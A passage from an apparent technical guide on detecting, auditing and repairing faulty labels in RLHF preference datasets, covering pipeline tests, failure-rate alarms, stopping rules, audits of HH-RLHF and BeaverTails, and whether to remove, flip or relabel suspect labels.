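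During collection, the developer can test the pipeline under normal conditions by mixing known pairs in with the real ones. Suppose 3.6 per cent of requests fail, as in the earlier example, and the software records a win for the second position each time. Known pairs with the better response second can't reveal this fault, because the label recorded after a failure is correct. Each known pair with the better response first has a 3.6 per cent chance of getting a wrong label. Fifty such pairs have an 84 per cent chance of producing at least one wrong label, and 100 have a 97 per cent chance. A working judge also makes occasional mistakes, so the developer should check whether the wrong labels favour one position and then read the stored replies.

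These chances assume that known pairs fail as often as real ones. Short, easy questions probably fail less, so the test set also needs long responses, sensitive topics and every language in the project. The known pairs need their own marker to keep them out of the training file. With human annotators, the two orders of a pair should go to different people, because the same person might remember their earlier choice. Wrong answers may come from careless annotation or from the software. The status field and click record help to tell these apart.

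An automatic checker needs to be tested on known wrong answers as well as known right ones, because tests with only right answers can't expose a checker that passes everything. It also needs to be tested on a program that never finishes. OpenAI lets developers run a grader on a single example before training, and its sample code tests a model's answer of "0.9" against a reference answer of 1.0.

### Check the sign with a small model

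A small training run can show whether the labels still mark the preferred text after storage, conversion and loading. The developer builds several hundred pairs with an obvious preference, such as a clear sentence against the same words in random order, and enters the verdicts into the pipeline as if a judge had just returned them. A small reward model trained on the exported file should then choose correctly on nearly all new pairs of the same kind. Accuracy near zero means something has reversed the labels, and accuracy near 50 per cent means the labels no longer reflect the preference.

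Common checks on the loss do not detect reversed labels. Deep Checker, an earlier tool that *torchtest2* describes, tests whether the loss starts at its expected value and whether the model can fit a single batch. When two responses have equal scores, the expected loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, whichever response is recorded as the winner. A model can also fit a batch of reversed labels as easily as a batch of correct ones.

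The test should continue into a short training run of the language model, to check that the rewarded behaviour becomes more common. The 2019 sign flip occurred downstream of the reward model, so testing the reward model alone would have missed it. Neither test detects a small share of default labels, because a model trained with 3.6 per cent false labels would still learn such an obvious preference.

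Repeating the small run in a second, independently written library can also expose errors in the training software. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) found 77 reproducible silent bugs among 1,168 issues users had reported for Keras, a widely used programming interface. A bug in the DeepSpeed library silently dropped part of the training data from each update, which affected TRL and other tools built on it. According to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026), this bug and another in the OpenRLHF library lowered the baseline results in several papers, making newer methods look better than they were. Fixing both brought the results level with those from verl, a separate library.

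### Set alarms by group

During collection or training, each response type, language and length needs its own failure-rate alarm, because an overall rate can hide a serious problem in one group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 requests are in Thai, and 150 of those fail, along with 210 of the other 9,500. The overall failure rate is 3.6 per cent, so an alarm set at 5 per cent stays off even though 30 per cent of the Thai requests fail.

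The alarm should apply only to groups with a minimum number of requests, since one failure in five means little. If 2 per cent of requests normally fail, a group of 500 requests should have about ten failures, and more than 20 would occur by chance in fewer than one check in 500. A developer should also investigate a failure rate that suddenly falls to zero. At a normal rate of 2 per cent, 1,000 requests without a failure are practically impossible, so a new error handler is probably hiding failures.

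The failure rate at which a project has to stop and investigate depends on how much uncertainty it can accept. The range of possible values for the true preference share is as wide as the failure rate, so a project that can accept a range of two percentage points has to stop and investigate when failures in a group exceed 2 per cent.

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists both the mean reward and a parse-error figure among the results of a reinforcement learning job. The mean reward alone is not enough, because it can rise while accuracy falls. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a case where this happened for 1,302 steps. The developer should also track the share of missing rewards and regularly test the model on a fixed set of questions with a separate checker.

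### When to stop the run

Stopping at every error would prevent most large labelling jobs from finishing. At a failure rate of 3.6 per cent, a job would stop after about 28 requests on average. One faulty pattern Yuan and colleagues found was an error handler that shut down a whole cluster in response to an overly general exception.

An outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, shows the effects of both crashing and continuing to run after the same fault. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) explains that a configuration file for the company's bot detection system had grown beyond its permitted size. Cloudflare's newer software crashed on the file, and visitors saw error pages. The older software kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots turned away many real visitors, and those who did not use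 them noticed nothing. During the incident, engineers moved two internal services back to older software because the damage there was smaller.

Returning a default value after an error is much harder to justify in a training pipeline than in a live service. On a live website, a default can be better than an error page, because a visitor who gets an error may not come back. A labelling job can resume an hour later with nothing lost, while a false label stays in the data until someone finds it.

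Pausing a training run wastes more computing time than pausing a labelling job, but detecting a fault late can waste far more. Jiang and colleagues describe a fault in the training of BLOOM-176B, a large open language model, that went unnoticed for ten days on 384 processors. That is about 92,000 processor-hours, compared with 384 for a one-hour pause. The team rescued the model, but needed nine more days to merge the copies of its weights that had drifted apart.

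Developers can also choose a middle option between stopping at the first error and ignoring errors. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stops at the first failed sample by default. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes settings that instead stop a run after a fixed number of failures, or when failures exceed a set share of samples, such as 10 per cent. It suggests tolerating some errors during development but none in production. According to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*, the tool can also retry failed samples, or finish the remaining ones before marking the run as failed.

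For preference data, the best rule depends on whether the failure is a known type. After a known failure such as a timeout, the program can record the status, leave the label empty and continue until a group reaches its threshold. An unfamiliar exception, a label without a valid status or a mismatch in the counts should stop the job immediately, because the program may already have stored false labels. If training is under way, the program should save a checkpoint and pause so that the developer can remove the affected rows and resume from the last checkpoint made before those rows entered the data.

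## Auditing and repairing an existing preference dataset

Someone who downloads a preference dataset usually has none of these safeguards. They don't have the code that wrote the labels, the request log may no longer exist, and the file may contain only prompts, chosen texts and rejected texts. An auditor can still find many faults by looking for patterns in the labels, but most of these patterns also have an innocent explanation.

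### Checks from cheap to costly

| Check | Sign of a default | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Count every category | No ties or skips, though the screen offered both | The publisher dropped them |
| Preference rate by position, time, annotator and batch | One batch leans sharply towards one position | One model's responses always came second in that batch |
| Identical or empty responses | The same position wins every identical pair | Annotators had to choose and clicked the nearest button |
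| Duplicates | The same pair has opposite labels | Two people disagreed |
| Scores against written reasons | A top score beside a harsh critique | The judge contradicted itself |
| Several reward models | All of them reject the label | The models share a bias |
| Blind relabelling | People agree with the label about half the time | The responses are equally good |

Counting the entries in each category, including missing labels, takes minutes. If a project sent 10,000 requests and 2 per cent failed, about 200 should have no label, so a file with exactly 10,000 labels needs an explanation. Rankings allow a sharper test. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so even a few rankings that exactly match the display order suggest that the software saved that order after a failure. The test is weaker for four responses, which have only 24 possible orders, because about 4 per cent of genuine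 rankings will match by chance.

Preference rates are most useful when the auditor calculates them for small groups of labels. Suppose a file has 10,000 labels, each position normally wins half the time, and 120 requests failed in one batch of 400. If failed requests default to the second position, the second response wins about 260 times in that batch instead of 200, which is six standard errors above normal. Across the whole file, the same fault moves the rate from 50 to 50.6 per cent, which could easily be chance. Long runs are another sign of a fault, because the chance of 20 or more consecutive wins for the same position in 10,000 random labels is about 1 in 100. If the file records how long each judgement took, a cluster at exactly 30 seconds points to a time limit.

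Many preference files lack timestamps and the responses' positions on the screen. HH-RLHF, for example, stores a chosen and a rejected text without their positions. When timestamps are missing, the auditor can use row order instead and check whether how often the longer response wins changes suddenly partway through the file.

### How many records to read

If a share $p$ of records contains an error, a random sample of $n$ records misses every one with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

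$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example of an error, an auditor needs to read 99 random records if the error affects 3 per cent of the file, 299 if it affects 1 per cent, and 2,995 if it affects 0.1 per cent. An auditor who reads 299 random records and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.

The formula assumes that the reader recognises every error. A reader who recognises only half of them needs 598 records instead of 299 to detect an error rate of 1 per cent. Errors are harder to recognise in a noisy dataset. If a quarter of the labels look doubtful for ordinary reasons, a sample of 299 contains about 75 doubtful labels, and three defaults among them will not stand out. Small groups also need their own samples, because 299 records from a file that is 5 per cent Thai will include only about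 15 in Thai.

Sorting by score can expose a concentrated fault much sooner than reading at random. In UltraFeedback, the sentiment filter flagged about 1,800 of 255,864 responses. An auditor would need to read 425 random responses for a 95 per cent chance of finding a flagged one. Almost all the flagged responses are among the 9,964 with the highest scores, and a random sample of 16 from that group would give the same chance.

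An auditor cannot estimate the error rate of the whole file from a sorted sample, because 18 per cent of those top records are suspect, compared with less than 1 per cent of all scores. Sorting also misses a default score in the middle of the scale, such as a 5 out of 10. The auditor should therefore read records from both ends of the sorted file and records with the most common exact value, then draw a random sample to estimate the overall rate.

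### Conflicting duplicates in BeaverTails

BeaverTails is a public dataset of questions and AI answers that annotators marked as safe or unsafe. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) compared the exact text of every question and answer in one of the dataset's files. Its 33,396 rows contained only 11,088 distinct pairs, and every pair appeared more than once. Of these pairs, 3,075 (27.7 per cent) were marked safe in some rows and unsafe in others. They note that the reasons for the conflicts are unspecified.

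Ordinary disagreement could explain nearly all of them. The dataset's paper, *BeaverTails* (2023), reports that each pair in the larger release received an average of 3.34 annotations from different crowdworkers. That release has 333,963 rows, ten times as many as the audited file, but the repeated rows in the smaller file probably also come from different people. *BeaverTails* also reports 81.68 per cent agreement on the safety labels. If two annotators disagree on 18.3 per cent of pairs, three will split on one and a half times as many, or 27.5 per cent, which is very close to the observed figure.

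This match does not rule out default labels. The agreement rate was probably calculated from the same stored labels, so any defaults would already have lowered it. With annotator IDs and times, an auditor could check whether the conflicts cluster in one person's work or in one hour. Without them, an auditor cannot tell by comparing duplicates whether the conflicts come from a software fault or real disagreement.

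AI annotators disagree about BeaverTails too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) gives examples with three causes. Some annotators apparently judged the prompt instead of the response. In other cases, the policy had a gap, or the annotators had different values, such as different views on sexual content. All three causes produce conflicting labels even when the software works correctly.

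In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used an automated framework to find and correct wrong labels in 11 safety datasets, some built from BeaverTails and Anthropic's data. They corrected an average of 6.16 per cent of the labels. That figure covers wrong labels of any origin, so it doesn't show how many came from error handling.

### What reward models find in HH-RLHF

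In each of three audits of HH-RLHF, reward model scores contradicted about a quarter of the labels.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the examples in a different random order. For each pair, it averaged the ten models' score gaps, meaning the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The average was negative for about 25 per cent of the training pairs. As a check, it used GPT-4 to relabel the validation pairs, grouped them by average gap into sets of 500, and compared GPT-4's choices with the recorded labels. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6 per cent of the labels where the gap was largest, 54.4 per cent where it was near zero, and 16.4 per cent where it was most negative.

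Many labels in that last group are probably wrong. In one training example with a strongly negative gap, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice. A misclick, a careless annotator or a default label would each produce the same record.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked preference labels against eight public reward models instead of training their own. All eight models agreed with the label on 37 per cent of pairs, one to three agreed on 18.7 per cent, and none agreed on 7.1 per cent.

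*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. The model contradicted 43 per cent of the human labels before training and 26 per cent after. GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled the pairs separately, matched the human label on 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model agreed with that label both times, but on only 34 per cent of those where it disagreed both times.

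*Secrets of RLHF* reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. The models contradict the labels less often than that, about a quarter of the time, so their contradiction rate is not evidence of a software fault.

Unanimous votes are more informative, but they are weaker evidence than they look because public reward models are far from independent. Eight independent models that were each wrong a quarter of the time would all be wrong on about 1 pair in 65,000. However, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data.

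Models trained on the dataset under audit may also have learned its defaults. Models may be worse at finding wrong labels on difficult items. In an experiment with image labels, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) recovered 39 per cent of wrong labels on images that people found easy. It recovered only 11 to 18 per cent on images where more than a tenth of annotators had missed the true class, and these images had most of the wrong labels. Preference data may behave differently, but if abstentions cluster on close pairs, defaults will be concentrated on the pairs where models are worst at detecting them.

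### Reading and relabelling the pairs

After the vote, Yeh and colleagues had people relabel a sample of the pairs. They drew 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement with the reward models, 160 in all, and gave each pair to three annotators. The annotators could prefer either response or say both were good or both were bad, and they explained every choice.

The researchers blamed human mislabelling for 64 per cent of the cases in which no reward model supported the original label and most of the new annotators also opposed it. The other causes were mostly subjective questions, different criteria and pairs of poor responses. When most annotators called both responses bad, it was usually because both gave harmful advice or both were wrong or irrelevant.

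The researchers inferred "mislabelling by humans" from the text of the responses and the annotators' notes. None of their six categories covers software faults, so a default that picked the worse response would look like human error. The 64 per cent therefore covers clear mistakes from any cause.

Relabelling is more informative when the auditor uses metadata to choose suspect pairs and adds a control group. Suppose the preference rates in one batch look suspicious. The auditor takes 200 pairs from it and 200 from ordinary batches, hides the original labels, shuffles the order and gives all 400 to the same people. If they reverse 25 per cent of the control labels, that is the normal rate of disagreement. A default label unrelated to quality is wrong about half the time, so a batch made up entirely of defaults should have a reversal rate near 50 per cent. If the rate is 35 per cent, about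 two-fifths of the batch may be defaults. If an error reversed every label in the batch, the rate would be about 75 per cent, because people would disagree with the reversed labels wherever they agreed with the originals.

Relabelling pairs of nearly equal responses also reverses about 50 per cent of the labels. The control pairs therefore need to be about as difficult as the suspect pairs, and the relabellers need a tie option. Even with these precautions, relabelling can show that a batch is abnormal but not that error handling caused it, because a careless annotator who labelled the whole batch would produce the same result.

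In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 HH-RLHF responses that crowdworkers had chosen as the more harmless of two, and judged each response without comparing it with the rejected one. Only 11.8 per cent were acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5 per cent were harmless because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or printing symbols, and 43.7 per cent were harmful.

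A label can correctly mark the less harmful of two harmful responses, so these figures do not mean that 88 per cent of the labels are wrong. The audit found a fault in what the project asked annotators to compare, and it cannot detect a reversed label or one filled in by default. It does show why empty and meaningless responses are worth checking for, since a model trained on pairs that contain them may learn that failing to answer is good.

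### Labels that an auditor can recompute

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a dataset in which every label can be traced to its inputs. Llama-3.3-70B answered fixed questions about each prompt and response, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the response was a refusal, rather than judging which response was better. Eight written rules then turned the answers for each response into one of five verdicts, from "helpful compliance" at the top to "harmful compliance" at the bottom, and the response with the higher verdict was labeled as preferred.

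The records include the answers, the rules and the ranking of verdicts, so anyone can recompute a label without calling the model again. Lyu and Rahmani did this for 481 pairs. They reproduced all 465 labels and the reasons the other 16 pairs had none. Eleven were ties, and in the other five the rules did not cover one of the responses.

Another test of the method used 200 prompts that people had annotated. The model gave a readable answer for 192. For the other eight, it refused or offered emotional support, and the program did not retry or fill in a default. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked as both harmful and about self-harm, so the failure rate was 4 per cent overall but 36 per cent in that group. A default would have added eight invented answers to the most sensitive part of the data.

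Checking whether each label follows from its stored inputs is the only audit described here that can separate a software fault from a disagreement about values. A label that fails the check, such as a default that was never derived from any inputs, must come from a fault in the software or the records. If a label passes, someone who disagrees with it can point to the answer or rule responsible.

Recomputing a label does not show that the inputs were right. Among readable answers, the model agreed with the human majority only 76 per cent of the time on whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions. The method also has to be in place when the labels are made. For an older dataset, the nearest substitutes are a status field or the judge's raw replies. An auditor with neither can usually identify suspicious labels but not their cause.

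### Restore, remove, flip or relabel

The first step in a repair is to ask the publisher for raw material. The judge's replies may survive in a provider's batch files, and a labelling company may have the original export with skips still marked. These can turn a suspicion into a known cause, which determines the right repair:

| What the auditor knows | Repair |
|---|---|
| The raw reply contains a different verdict | Restore that verdict |
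| The log shows that no verdict arrived | Remove the label, then relabel if the topic has too few left |
| A bug reversed every label in a batch | Flip the batch after checking a sample |
| Several people reject the label, cause unknown | Replace it with their votes and keep the original in another column |
| People disagree, cause unknown | Keep the label and the individual votes |

Flipping labels repairs a reversal but not a default. In the earlier example, 800 failed requests all became wins for the short response, and 480 of those labels were wrong. Flipping all 800 would correct the 480 but make the other 320 wrong, while removing all 800 would leave no wrong labels from the failed requests.

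Experiments on cleaning without a known cause also favour removal. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods on four datasets. One method used six public reward models and treated a label as unreliable if more than half of them rejected it. The researchers then removed or flipped those labels, trained Llama3-8B with DPO, and scored its responses with a separate reward model:

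| Dataset | No cleaning | Labels removed | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs helped on all four datasets, while flipping their labels did worse than no cleaning on three. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs and found that many had vague prompts and two poor responses, so reversing the label could not help. *Secrets of RLHF* did get better reward models by flipping, but only for the labels that its ten models contradicted most strongly.

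These scores do not show how many of the removed labels were wrong. Yeh and Li point out that preference data have no ground truth, so nobody can count the correct labels that a filter discards. The final scores also come from a reward model, which may favour the same responses as the six reward models used to filter the data. GPT-4o, a different kind of judge, also favoured the models trained on the filtered data, which makes the benefit more credible.

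### Whether cleaning erases minority preferences

Cleaning by agreement removes unusual labels, which can reflect an annotator's minority view. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that treating disagreement as noise silences these views, particularly on subjective questions such as toxicity. It adds that a team can raise its agreement score by removing annotators who disagree, then mistake the higher score for better data.

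Cleaning a preference dataset by model agreement would delete most of the pairs that one method uses to train reward models on minority preferences. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) scores a minority group's pairs with a general reward model and keeps only those where the model contradicts the group's label, which make up a third to a half of the data.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) ranked annotators by three common reliability scores and removed the lowest-scoring ones. They used two datasets in which the collectors had identified the spammers by other means. Removing under 5 per cent of annotators worked best. With every method, removing more moved the average label further from that of the genuine annotators, even though 15 to 19 per cent of the annotators were spammers.

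The filters also tended to miss spammers, most of whom answered much as everyone else did. The spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Most filters did poorly in tests with simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer, because these spammers often agreed with the majority. For the same reason, the filters would keep labels from a software default that writes the most common answer, while removing those of honest annotators who disagree with the majority.

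More annotators help separate a minority view from a mistake, but three are often too few. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, notes that a two-to-one split could mean that the annotators have different standards or that one of them misread the post. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each annotator's preference, as a later version of HelpSteer2 does, so that users can see whether the same people consistently dissent.

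The objection is strong when a label is removed only because a model disagrees with it. It does not apply to labels identified from the log as defaults, because no annotator chose them and removing them discards no one's opinion. The objection is still relevant to who should relabel those pairs. If most of the failures were in Thai, having English speakers relabel the pairs would restore the number of labels but not the preferences of the people whose answers were lost.

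### Tracing copies and trained models

A widely used dataset can pass its errors on to many models. Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 200 models whose publishers list HH-RLHF as training data on Hugging Face. The real number is probably higher, because publishers may not list the dataset or may have used it through another collection. The Skywork collection draws on more than 40 public sources. For most of the collection, Liu and colleagues kept a pair without rechecking it if their reward model assigned high confidence to the label, so a false label that matches the model's bias can remain.

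Deriving a new dataset from an existing one can also multiply a labelling error. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) converts BeaverTails into pairs by matching every safe response to a prompt with every unsafe one, and drops prompts that lack either kind. Suppose a prompt has five safe responses and a fault marks one as unsafe. The conversion should drop the prompt, but instead it produces four false pairs. That project later relabelled its pairs, but a project that relied on the original labels would keep all four.

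To trace affected records, the publisher can release a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the text) for each prompt and its pair of responses. Row numbers are unreliable because people shuffle and filter files. The fingerprint should be the same whichever response comes first, so that it also matches copies with the label reversed. Cleaned versions need tracing too. Yeh and colleagues released a version of HH-RLHF with labels flipped where they contradicted the scores of all eight reward models, so anyone who merges it with the original will have opposite labels for about 7 per cent of the pairs.

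### Whether to retrain

Correcting the dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Retraining a large model is expensive, and evenly spread errors in 1 or 2 per cent of labels may have had no noticeable effect. The case for retraining is stronger if the errors all favour one feature, affect a whole topic or language, or were used to train a model that labels data for other models.

To inform the decision, the developer can train a small model on the original labels and again on the repaired ones, with several random seeds, and compare the behaviour that the fault would have affected. Lyu and Rahmani ran a similar comparison, though not to repair a fault. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 465 pairs under two sets of labels that differed on 65 pairs, with five seeds for each set.

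With the newer labels, the model refused harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous 3.0 percentage points less often (95 per cent interval 1.8 to 4.2). There was no detectable difference in how often it refused toxic requests. A developer who had tested only toxic requests would have concluded that changing 14 per cent of the labels made no difference.

If the small models differ, the developer should retrain the reward model and then any language model that learned from its scores. If they do not, the developer can reasonably leave the large model alone, provided the test covered the affected topics and languages. The developer should still replace the faulty file, because the next model may train on it for longer or with a weaker penalty for drifting from its starting point.
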